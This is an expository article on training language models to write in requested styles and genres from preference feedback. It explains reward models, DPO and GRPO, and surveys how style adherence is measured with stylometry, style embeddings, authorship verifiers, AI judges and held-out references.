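# Training language models to write in requested styles and genres from preference feedback

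## How does preference feedback teach a model to write in a style?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. It first trains on a very large amount of text, which teaches it to continue whatever comes before. In preference training, which comes next, a person or another program compares texts the model has written and marks the better ones, and an algorithm changes the model to make texts like the marked ones more probable. Developers use this method mostly to make chat assistants more helpful, and many studies of AI writing use it to reward general quality, but it isn't specific to either aim. If the judge consistently picks the text that reads more like a ship's log, the same algorithm pushes the model towards writing ship's logs.

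In an early demonstration of training for style, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, continue short book excerpts by 24 tokens each. Labellers compared four continuations at a time and picked the most vividly descriptive one or, in a separate run, the most positive in sentiment. After about 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the model before preference training 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment. Using 20,000 choices brought almost no further improvement. The test covered only about a sentence of text at a time, and the graders came from the same firm as the labellers whose choices trained the model, a circularity that Ziegler and colleagues point out. Each run also taught a single style, so the model trained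 for descriptiveness was always vivid and did not learn to switch style on request.

### Style, genre and register

Linguists use the terms register, genre and style to describe how kinds of text differ, and Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats them as three perspectives on the same text. A register is a variety of language that suits a situation. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other. Genre features are the conventions that structure a complete text, such as the way a letter begins and ends, and they may occur only once in a text. Style features reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, as when one novelist tells a scene in long, winding sentences and another tells a similar scene in short ones.

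Scholars don't agree on what separates genre, register and style, according to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of programs that rewrite text in a different style. It notes that a formal register can appear in both academic prose and a sonnet. Research on language models mostly uses "style" in a broad sense that includes register, to mean how a text is written (its diction, syntax, rhythm and voice) as distinct from what it says. A genre convention is a feature that readers expect of a kind of text, such as a sonnet's rhyme scheme. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) observes that some conventions are explicit and others implicit. This matters for training because a short program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but nobody has written a complete rule for how long a ghost story should wait before revealing its ghost. For implicit conventions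 like that one, a judge's preference may be the only usable signal.

A requested style comes from the prompt and changes with it, while the default style is how a model writes when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the default style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm, and credits preference training with the warm, engaging manner of today's assistants. General writing quality is separate from both, since a polished paragraph in the usual assistant manner can be good writing and still fail completely as a ship's log. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the distinction between requested and default style to score responses. A response is a "full-match" if the requested style dominates throughout, a "partial-match" if the response reverts to the default along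 the way, and a "no-match" if it is in the default style from start to finish.

Prompting is often not enough to change a model's default style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) put a few samples of an everyday author's writing in the prompt, with no additional training, and measured how closely the model's output matched that author's style. The samples helped, but the models of that year still struggled, especially with informal writing. Preference training is one way to try to do better.

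### One preference pair, and the score behind it

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the harbour at dawn as an entry in a ship's log." The model writes two responses. Response A reads: "05:40. Wind north-west, light. Fog lifting off the breakwater. Two trawlers outbound." Response B reads: "As dawn broke over the sleepy harbour, golden light danced on the water and the gulls sang of a new day." A judge prefers A. The two responses and the judge's choice form a preference pair.

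The pair records an order and no grade. In early trials Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, while comparisons turned out almost as useful on synthetic tasks. To get from orders back to numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

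If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A is preferred is 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69%, because only the difference matters. The scores can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but they can't show whether the winner is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the winners in a dataset would earn 8 out of 10 and the losers 6, so a model that already writes at 9 may get worse by imitating the winners.

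A reward model is a language model whose final layer produces a single number, the score, instead of next-token probabilities. Training minimises −log P(winner over loser), where log is the natural logarithm. For the harbour pair, this loss is 0.37 when the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, and 1.17 when those scores are swapped. Over thousands of pairs, training adjusts the scores to match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

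### From scores to a changed model

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. Simply maximising its reward goes wrong, because the reward model has learned from ordinary text and its scores mean little for text of a very different kind. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response, and πref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before preference training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

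The penalty weight, β, makes a large difference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) restate the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, a β of 1 raises the odds of A against B by a factor of about 2.2, while a β of 0.1 raises them by a factor of about 3,000. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference, which a judge would express 69% of the time, into near certainty.

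In style training, the KL penalty also serves to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for this when they asked their labellers to judge style. In a companion experiment with an automatic sentiment score, they found that letting the policy move further from the reference model raised the reward but made the text less natural. However, the training is supposed to change the reference model's own style, and a penalty strong enough to protect coherence also preserves some of that style.

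Reinforcement learning is the older way to pursue this objective: the policy writes, the reward model scores, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round, so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves a loss for the policy itself:

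loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(A|x)/πref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/πref(B|x)) ] ).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes A about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model (a log-ratio of +2) and B about 0.37 times as probable (a log-ratio of −1). With β at 0.1, the bracket is 3, the product is 0.3, σ(0.3) is 0.574 and the loss is about 0.55. Each step tends to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The harbour pair's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.43.

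But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a loss of 0.55, even though the policy has become less likely to write the good log entry. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list this among the ways DPO can lower its loss, and propose variants that specify whether each response's probability should rise or fall. This seems a real hazard for style, because a policy can become less likely to write about the gulls and the golden light without becoming more likely to write like the log.

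*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics problems. The paper doesn't cover writing, but the procedure can be used with any reward. The policy writes a fresh group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four log entries get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.224, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Every token in an entry receives that entry's advantage, so the update makes the wording of the two better entries more probable and the wording of the two worse ones less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the objective directly includes the KL penalty.

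These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by one less gives ±1.16 and ±0.39. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same advantages as the four rewards above. So when all the samples are about equally log-like, a tiny difference in reward, which may have nothing to do with style, still produces a full-size update.

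### Where the judgments come from

The formulas do not specify who or what supplies the preference. Human comparisons are the most direct source, but they are noisy. On four-way sentiment choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of that noise comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous forced choices cannot in general distinguish these causes from each other or from a judge's wish to answer "neither". For example, if half the judges always prefer terse logs and half always prefer colourful ones, the data look the same as if every judge had tossed a coin.

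An expert editor can create a preference pair by rewriting a response. The edited version becomes the winner and the original the loser, so the two texts share their content and much of their wording. Upvotes cost far less to collect. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses readers' votes to rank replies to the same Reddit post, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that two such replies need not be very comparable. A reply may also get votes because it contains a joke or a useful fact, or was posted early, rather than for its style.

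An authorship verifier is a program that estimates whether two texts have the same author. A model's output can be compared with the target author's real writing, and the verifier's estimate can serve directly as the reward, without anyone having to describe the author's style. Because this reward measures only similarity, a dull page with the author's habits can score well.

AI feedback replaces the human judge with another language model. People still supply the standard, either as general principles ("prefer the response that a working sailor would find credible") or as a rubric, a written list of criteria with scores. A rubric might give two points for including a time and a wind direction, and two for avoiding figurative language. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as weak human supervision, since people write the rubric and the model labels the responses. How accurately such models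 judge writing is a separate question.

A language model can also act as the editor. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 32,000 prompts and had the stronger GPT-4-turbo revise each one as lightly as possible. The revision was the winner in each pair and the original was the loser. On average, the two shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% when an AI judge chose between two samples from the small model and 18% when the samples came from other models. Training on the revised pairs gave the best results, with a gain of 7.65% on a benchmark of general ability. The training rewarded clarity, correctness and engagement, so the results are not evidence about requested styles. Still, pairs that differ only in manner would be appealing for style work.

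### Training on example texts instead

Supervised fine-tuning needs no comparisons. The developer collects prompts with finished responses and trains the model to predict each next token of the response. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes this pairing as the usual instruction-and-response format. For the harbour task, the responses could be a thousand real log entries.

*DeepSeekMath* describes the methods with one formula, in which a coefficient scales how strongly training pushes each token up or down. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so every token of every example gets the same upward push and no text is pushed down. A model fine-tuned only on log entries therefore learns to mention fog and trawlers with the same force as it learns the clipped syntax. In GRPO the coefficient varies with the reward and can be negative. Lambert draws the same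 contrast less formally, saying that fine-tuning on examples works token by token towards a particular text, while preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Comparing whole responses should suit style, because much of style, such as rhythm or a consistent voice, belongs to the passage rather than to any one word.

Preference training that samples from the policy can only choose among things the policy already writes, so training on example texts is not really an inferior method. If all four samples in a group resemble response B, GRPO will reinforce the least bad of them. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner substantially, and they can also introduce a kind of text that the model would almost never have produced unprompted. The usual recipe is therefore supervised fine-tuning first, then preference training. Ziegler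 and colleagues did the same on a small scale, fine-tuning GPT-2 on books before any labeller compared its continuations.

### What a pair leaves open

A judge might prefer response A to response B when A has shorter sentences, uses fewer words, mentions a time of day and avoids metaphors. The preference does not show which of these differences led to the choice. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem because paired texts differ in many ways, some irrelevant to the judge's choice, and the training signal covers them all together.

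Suppose a reward model adds up points for just two features, short sentences and plain, literal description. Response A has both and B has neither. The model could give 0.8 points for short sentences and none for literalness, none for short sentences and 0.8 for literalness, or 0.4 for each. All of these settings put A ahead by 0.8, predict the judge's choice with 69% probability and have a loss of 0.37. They give different scores only to a text that has one feature without the other, such as "The light danced. The gulls sang. Hope rose." This text scores as high as A if all the points are for short sentences, and as low as B if they are all for literalness. Ten thousand more pairs like A and B would not show how to divide the points, but pairs that differ in only one of the features would.

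A proxy is a feature that accompanies the requested style in the training signal and can raise the reward even when the style is absent. The best-known example is length, in training for general quality. In the preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the preferred responses tended to be longer, partly because AI judges rate longer answers higher and partly because the larger model that wrote many of the preferred responses is wordier. Models trained on such pairs often learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. To counter this, the developers limited the difference in length between the two responses in each chat pair to 100 tokens.

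Whether a feature is a proxy for the requested style depends on the request. If the prompt asks for a description of a harbour in the style of a ship's log, short sentences are part of the style, so the reward should favour them. Suppose the prompt instead asks for the harbour as an ironic travel writer would describe it. If the judges always choose the more ironic version, and those versions happen to have shorter sentences, the policy can earn more reward by shortening its sentences without making the description more ironic.

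Pairing the same responses under different prompts partly solves this problem. Suppose a dataset contains responses A and B twice, once under the log prompt with A as the winner and once under a prompt for a tourist brochure with B as the winner. A reward model that ignores the prompt can get at most 50% accuracy on these two comparisons, so to reduce its loss further it must connect the features of the text with the request. Data on general quality rarely contain such reversals, and a feature that wins under nearly every prompt is likely to become part of the default style. Even the reversed pairs would not show whether the clipped syntax or the "05:40" made A the better log.

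## How is adherence to a requested style measured?

Style adherence is how closely an output matches the style or genre that the prompt requested. Researchers measure it with methods ranging from word counts to panels of readers. To check whether a model has learned to write ships' log entries, for example, they must compare its entries with real ships' logs, one captain's logs, a written description of the style, or a rule about its form. All of these measures respond to things besides style, above all to what a text is about, so a model can raise its style score by writing about the same fog and trawlers as the reference texts.

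### Counting words and constructions

Stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, has long relied on counts. Writers differ in how often they use function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little subject matter. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. In 81.5% of cases, the frequencies of 60 function words were enough to tell which of two students had written a text. Accuracy rose to 88.1% with 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

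Burrows's Delta turns such counts into a distance between texts. The researcher takes the most frequent words in a collection, works out how often each one occurs in each text, and converts that rate into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average absolute difference over the n words:

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|.

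If a captain's logs have z-scores of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.2 for three words, and a model's entries have −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, the absolute differences are 1.4, 0.4 and 0, and Delta is their mean, 0.6. Real comparisons use many more words. The z-scores keep a very common word such as "the" from outweighing all the others.

Douglas Biber's 1988 multidimensional analysis groups features of vocabulary and grammar, from a set of 67, whose frequencies tend to rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in fiction and rare in legal contracts, so they count towards one dimension, which runs from narrative to non-narrative writing. English has six such dimensions. Another runs from involved writing, which resembles conversation, to informational writing, and a third runs from references that depend on the situation ("over there", "yesterday") to explicit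 ones.

Features are easy to count, and a researcher can see exactly which ones changed, but the counts don't isolate style. Wang reviews a study of Greek newspaper articles by two writers, in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Which writer used longer sentences depended on whether they were writing about culture or politics. When the researchers kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier could no longer tell the topics apart, but its accuracy at identifying the writer fell only from 96% to 93%. Careful selection of measures therefore helps to remove the effect of topic, but genre may be harder to remove. In an early pilot study, one writer's literary criticism looked unlike his crime fiction, which resembled other people's crime fiction. A low Delta between a model's story and a novelist's books may only mean that both are fiction.

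### Scaling a shift by human variation

A raw difference on one of Biber's dimensions is hard to interpret, because human texts drift too. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured that drift and used it as the yardstick. They took English texts of many kinds, gave the first 500 words to a model with an instruction to continue in the same manner and style, and compared the continuation with what the human author wrote next. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, got no instruction. The benchmark thus measures how well a model keeps to a given style, not how good its writing is. For each dimension, the score is

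b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part).

The score on each dimension is the difference between the human and model averages divided by the standard error of the human drift. A difference of 3 points gives a score of 30 if the standard error is 0.1, but only 6 if it is 0.5. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared dimension scores.

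This makes the dimensions comparable, but the same average shift gives a higher score when there are more texts, because the standard error shrinks. With 400 texts, the standard error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 20 would correspond to an average shift of one standard deviation. A score of 30 therefore does not mean that the model drifts thirty times as far as a person. Because the benchmark averages over texts, a model that is too conversational in half of them and too stiff in the other half could also score well. Milička and colleagues also plot individual texts, which would reveal this.

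In English, most of the 16 models shifted texts from involved towards informational writing and from situation-dependent towards explicit reference, but reproduced the degree of narrative fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two parts of those texts. In Czech, the best overall score was close to 40, where lower is better, and even the worst English scores were only slightly higher. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often did worse than base models, and in one comparison the additional shift was mainly in fiction. This fits the idea that assistant training pulls requested styles towards the default style, although the comparison doesn't separate preference training from the other training steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

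### Style embeddings

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts in similar styles. To score an output, a researcher usually takes the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference text, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The network learns which features to use from pairs of texts, so those features depend on how its developers chose the pairs.

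LUAR, a widely used embedding, was trained on Reddit posts to place texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart. But people often return to the same subjects, so a network can succeed at this partly by recognising topics. Anna Wegmann and colleagues built Style-Embedding in 2022 to try to remove this shortcut. Each training example contains two comments that one person wrote in different conversations and a comment by someone else from one of those conversations, so matching comments by topic gives the wrong answer. StyleDistance goes further and uses artificial texts generated to separate style from topic.

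Wang reports an experiment on Reddit comments that suggests how much the shortcut matters. It measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained without controlling for topic had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when both authors came from the same conversation.

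*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that no embedding was best at everything. The table shows some of the results on a scale of 0 to 100. Retrieval means finding an author's other texts in a large pool. A system scores 100 if it always ranks the right text first and 50 if it always ranks it second. Verification is scored by AUC. In the decoy test, the embedding has to match texts by style when one candidate has the right topic but the wrong style.

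| Embedding | Retrieval | Verification, topic can help | Verification, topic cannot help | Decoy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| Style-Embedding | 45.9 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.2 |

LUAR is far ahead at retrieval, but it loses its lead in verification when topic is no longer a useful cue, and it selects the decoy about nine times in ten. Part of StyleDistance's advantage on the decoys comes from having been trained on two of the eleven datasets. Without those two, it is only about two points ahead of Style-Embedding. The choice of embedding can therefore determine whether a system that borrows an author's subjects appears to imitate that author well.

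An embedding's score also doesn't explain what in the text produced it. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) addressed this by translating embeddings back into instructions. They collected 1,010 style features, such as short, punchy words or antithesis, in 26 categories. Three open models then answered questions under random combinations of these features, producing 1.8 million texts with known style instructions. They then trained a small network to convert a text's embedding into input for a frozen language model, which writes the instructions in English. On new texts, these recovered instructions matched the real ones better than descriptions that a language model wrote after reading the text. The descriptions did worse even than instructions drawn at random from the dataset, though the random ones had the advantage of being in the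 right format.

The recovered instructions also worked as prompts. When a model followed them to answer a different question, the embedding of its answer was closer to that of the original text than with the comparison methods, by 12.9% for machine-written originals and 26.1% for human ones. LUAR and StyleDistance, which were not used in training, showed the same trend. This is good evidence that embeddings carry information about tone, vocabulary and sentence structure as well as topic. But success was again measured by the distance between embeddings rather than by readers' judgments, and the data were all English answers to online questions.

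### Authorship verifiers and shared wording

An authorship verifier has a narrower task, judging whether the same person wrote two texts. Some verifiers compare embeddings or word frequencies. The impostors method checks whether the two texts resemble each other more than they resemble a set of texts by other people. A general language model can also verify authorship after fine-tuning or with a suitable prompt, but a large model will not necessarily do it well. In a small retrieval test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR ranked the right author first in 83% of cases, while GPT-5.2 did so in 59% and used more than 750 times as much computation.

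A high verifier score doesn't prove that a model has learned the author's style. Wang cites a benchmark labelled as cross-topic on which a model using only content words (mostly nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) reached an AUC of 0.95. In another experiment, a classifier that had recognised every author correctly fell to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the fan-fiction worlds the authors were writing about. When a verifier supplies the training reward, the policy can exploit any reliance on topic.

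Researchers can reduce the influence of topic on style measurements by comparing different people within one conversation, or by hiding the content words. *STEB* relies on controlled pairs, while *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) masks varying proportions of the content words in the training data and compares how well the resulting embeddings rank authors. Both remedies are imperfect because an author's favourite nouns and verbs are part of their style. If a captain always calls the sea "the drink", masking the nouns hides that habit as well as the subject.

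### AI judges and readers

An AI judge can work from a description alone or compare an output with a reference text. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested judges and other measures in 636 cases from eight kinds of writing. In each case, the measure had to pick which of two candidates was closer in style to a reference. In the easiest task, one candidate was by the reference's author and the other came from a different kind of writing. A harder task used candidates by two human authors in the same kind of writing. In the hardest, a language model wrote both candidates for the same request, but only one prompt included a sample of the author's work.

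The best judge, GPT-4.1, was 96% accurate on the easiest task, 81% on the two human authors and 68% on the machine-written texts. StyleDistance scored 93%, 67% and 58% on the same tasks. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, reached 63% on the machine-written texts, within the margin of error of GPT-4.1's result. Comparisons between machine-written texts matter most for preference training because the candidates usually come from a single policy. Some of the difficulty may come from the test itself, which counts the text written with the author's sample as correct even if the generating model made little use of the sample.

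Small judge models did poorly. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 28%, well below guessing, when the prompt let it answer "both" or "none", and about 51%, roughly the same as guessing, when the prompt allowed only two answers. Combining measures was more useful. A majority vote among three overlap measures and two embeddings averaged 77%, compared with 73% for the best of the five alone. Adding other measures to GPT-4.1 brought no significant gain.

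Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, compared Style-Embedding with a GPT-4o judge on a related task. For each of 600 human texts, the study paired the real continuation of a 500-word opening with one by a model instructed to keep the style. The embedding method chose the continuation closer to the opening, and the judge chose the one it thought the original author had written. When GPT-4o wrote the model continuations, the embedding method was right 81.5% of the time and the judge 67.7%. When Llama-70B wrote them, the figures were 80.5% and 84.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judge did worse on text from its own model, perhaps because it mistook familiar writing for human writing.

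The differences between genres are much larger than the averages suggest. On GPT-4o's continuations of fiction, the judge was right in 96% of cases and the embedding in 70%. On podcast transcripts, the embedding was right every time and the judge only 33% of the time, so the judge usually mistook the machine's version for the human one. A model trained on such a judge's preferences to write natural speech might well learn to write something tidier than speech. But the task does not quite test whether the judge recognises a style, because Abbas told it that one continuation came from a language model. It could therefore succeed by spotting a typical machine phrase without comparing styles. The experiment also used only one judge and one prompt.

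Readers can also judge style in a blinded forced choice. A reader sees a reference passage and two candidates, without learning who or what wrote them, and must pick the candidate closer in style. Researchers have used this design to test imitations of particular authors. It is the most direct test of whether people notice a resemblance, and the blinding keeps opinions about machines from deciding the choice. It is also slow, and readers disagree. In a brief study by Jangra and colleagues, agreement between people was 0.64 on style and 0.78 on content. A reader may favour the better-written text or the more interesting subject, so the candidates should have the same content and the question should be about style. Even then, a win shows only that one candidate is closer than the other, and both may be far from the reference.

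### Seen and held-out references

Even a good verifier gives a misleading score if the reference texts are the wrong ones. Researchers often adapt a model to an author with a handful of examples, then score its outputs against the same examples. Jung and An (2026), in *SeenRef*, found this in all three published protocols they read. The alternative is to score against a held-out reference, a text by the target author that the system never saw. *SeenRef*'s experiments, from November 2026, measure the difference between the two approaches. The requested style in these experiments is that of a particular person, and most of the systems learned it from example texts rather than from preferences.

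The Korean experiment used one Wikipedia discussion comment from each of 294 authors. A language model reduced each comment to a list of content points. For each author, Jung and An then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights for the language model Qwen3-8B, on up to eight of the author's other comments. The adapter's task was to reconstruct the original comment from its content points. The verifier can score both the original comment and the adapter's version. For comparison, the researchers also scored versions written by a different author's adapter and by the model without an adapter. They repeated the experiment in English with 160 authors.

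Their Korean verifier is a fine-tuned language model that scores how likely two texts are to have the same author. With one of the adapter's training texts as the reference, the adapter's outputs scored on average 0.32 below the authors' real comments. With the average over held-out texts (usually four) as the reference, the same outputs scored 0.70 below. The inflation index is the difference between these gaps:

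inflation = [seen score of output − seen score of original] − [held-out score of output − held-out score of original] = −0.32 − (−0.70) = +0.38.

If anything by that author easily matches a training text, the original's score rises too, and the subtraction cancels the effect. The remaining difference is the benefit the seen reference gives the adapter in particular. The 95% interval runs from +0.25 to +0.53, but the verifier has no fixed scale, so the sign of the index means more than its size.

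In English, LUAR scored the adapters slightly above the real authors when the reference texts came from the training data, and level with them when the references were held out. The higher score can hardly mean that the adapters matched the authors' style better than the authors themselves did. Switching from held-out to training references raised the scores of the other author's adapter and the model without an adapter by less than half as much. The references also affected AI judges. With training texts to compare against, Claude models preferred the right author's adapter to another author's 75.4% of the time, but with held-out texts the figure dropped to 63.4%.

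Memorising the training texts is neither necessary nor sufficient for inflation. Jung and An tested memorisation as an explanation because eight short comments are easy to learn by heart. They gave each adapter the content points of its own training texts and counted how often it reproduced at least 100 consecutive characters. The standard adapters did so in 95.5% of cases. Adapters that had gone through the training texts only twice did so in 1.7% of cases, yet their inflation was also +0.38. Adapters with 32 training texts did so in 96.2% of cases, but their inflation was only +0.13, with an interval that included zero.

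Copying training text into the new comments doesn't explain the effect either. Only one output shared a run of 40 characters with its training reference. Masking every eight-character sequence that a text shared with its reference reduced the inflation from +0.52 to +0.43 (the starting point is higher here because both figures use a single held-out text). The topics of the references made no difference. Inflation rose weakly with the overall similarity between an output and the training text, from 0.19 in the least similar quarter of cases to 0.68 in the most similar. The adapters may pick up traits of those particular texts without quoting them, but the experiments don't identify those traits.

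Jung and An detected no inflation in several other settings, but most of these results have limitations. With 32 training texts, the interval runs from −0.05 to +0.31, so a sizeable effect remains possible. Stopping the standard training at the lowest loss on held-out texts also made the inflation undetectable, but it raised the share of broken outputs, such as those with endless repetition, from 6.8% to 32.6%. A rerun of AuthorMix, one of the three published systems, showed no inflation, but it used far less training than the original, so the published scores remain untested. A model that saw the references only in its prompt showed no inflation on the two main English verifiers. TinyStyler, another of the published systems, also showed none on those verifiers, but it did show inflation on Style-Embedding, the embedding it takes as input.

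Scoring against the author's real comment brings back the problem of shared wording, because the content points had kept 30.6% of the original words. On chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, the list of points scored 27.91 against the original, and the adapter's comment scored 27.87. The adapter came out closer to the author than the model without an adapter only when the researchers removed the list's words from both texts. Even then, the adapters may largely have learned how people write on Wikipedia discussion pages, because in a further test, training for the individual author did not raise the chrF score of an adapter that all the authors shared.

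Jung and An also used the held-out score to choose between outputs. After filtering out samples that missed content points or copied training texts, they picked the best of eight by this score, and the chosen outputs were closer to the real comments than the default ones. In a pilot with 50 comments, DPO on the same choices brought no detectable gain. They advise never using training texts as references, averaging over several unseen texts and reporting how many, and comparing directly with the author's own text on the same content where one exists. They designed a rating task for human readers, but only AI judges have completed it, so it is unknown whether readers would agree with the held-out scores.

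### Matching the measure to the request

The best-supported way to measure adherence to an author's voice is to compare outputs with several held-out references using an authorship verifier or style embedding, and to report the same score for a system trained on a different author. If the outputs may share subjects with the references, Style-Embedding or StyleDistance is safer than LUAR alone. Agreement between different kinds of measure is stronger evidence than a high score on one. If the aim is for people to recognise the voice, blinded readers' judgments should take precedence over automatic scores.

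A general tone, such as irony or warmth, is not the style of a single author, so there is no authorship to verify. Wang points out that a measure can recognise formality well but be unable to identify authors, and vice versa. A capable AI judge with a clear description of the tone is probably the most practical option, provided that blinded readers check a sample of its decisions. Biber's dimensions help when the tone shows in the grammar, as in formal or conversational writing, but would be of little use for irony, which can leave the grammar unchanged.

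Adherence to a fixed form is much easier to measure, because a program can count a sonnet's lines whatever the poem is about. Checking rhyme requires a pronunciation dictionary and some tolerance for half-rhymes, and implicit conventions still need a judge model or a human reader. When a prompt asks for a sonnet in a particular poet's voice, the form and the voice should get separate scores, because a combined score could be high for a poem that has fourteen perfectly rhymed lines but doesn't sound like the poet.

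## Can a model be trained to write like a particular author?

A model can be trained to write like a particular author, at least for passages of a few hundred words. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), expert readers compared imitations of famous authors without knowing who or what had written them. They usually thought a fine-tuned model had captured the author's style better than a trained human writer had. But that model learned from example texts, with no preference training for the task. Other studies have rewarded models for resembling an author, and the models' automatic scores rose, sometimes by a lot, but it is much less clear that readers would notice the improvement.

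### Rewriting a text in someone else's style

Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, introduced ASTRAPOP, a method for rewriting a text in another person's style while keeping its meaning. They used a language model to paraphrase many people's texts into neutral English, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. This gave them a model that could add a style to plain text. They then trained it further with the reward

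R = T + A − (LP^α − 1).

T is the output's similarity to the target author's texts, and A is 1 minus its similarity to the source author's texts. Both similarities are computed with LUAR, the style embedding trained on Reddit posts. LP is a length penalty, which the researchers added because training without it sometimes produced models that wrote almost nothing. At their setting of α = 0.5, the bracket is 0 when the output is as long as the source text and about 0.28 when it is half as long.

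The method was tested on 100 source and 100 target authors from Reddit. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the target author and 1 means a complete match, the score was 0.137 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.164 after DPO. The share of rewrites closer to the target author than to the source author rose from 32% to 44%, while similarity of meaning fell from 0.754 to 0.733. The gains are modest, and LUAR supplied both the reward and the style scores.

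The gains were larger for group styles. In a second task, the model rewrote English essays to resemble those of people with a different native language, such as Arabic or Japanese. The best version scored 0.655 for movement towards the target style, compared with 0.286 after fine-tuning. However, human judges also saw three examples of each style and chose which style a rewrite matched. They did not choose the target style significantly more often for ASTRAPOP than for the other three systems, and they rated ASTRAPOP significantly lower than two of those systems for preserving content. In one example, the model had picked up the target style's all-lowercase text, space before each comma and misspelling "alot", which are among the easiest habits to detect and copy.

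Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, tried to protect the meaning by using a combined reward for target style strength, as scored by a classifier, similarity of meaning to the source, and fluency. Their main dataset has eleven broad styles, including tweets and Shakespeare, so it mostly doesn't cover individual authors. For each source text, the model wrote several rewrites, and the ones with the highest and lowest rewards formed a preference pair. After training on these pairs, the improved model produced the next set.

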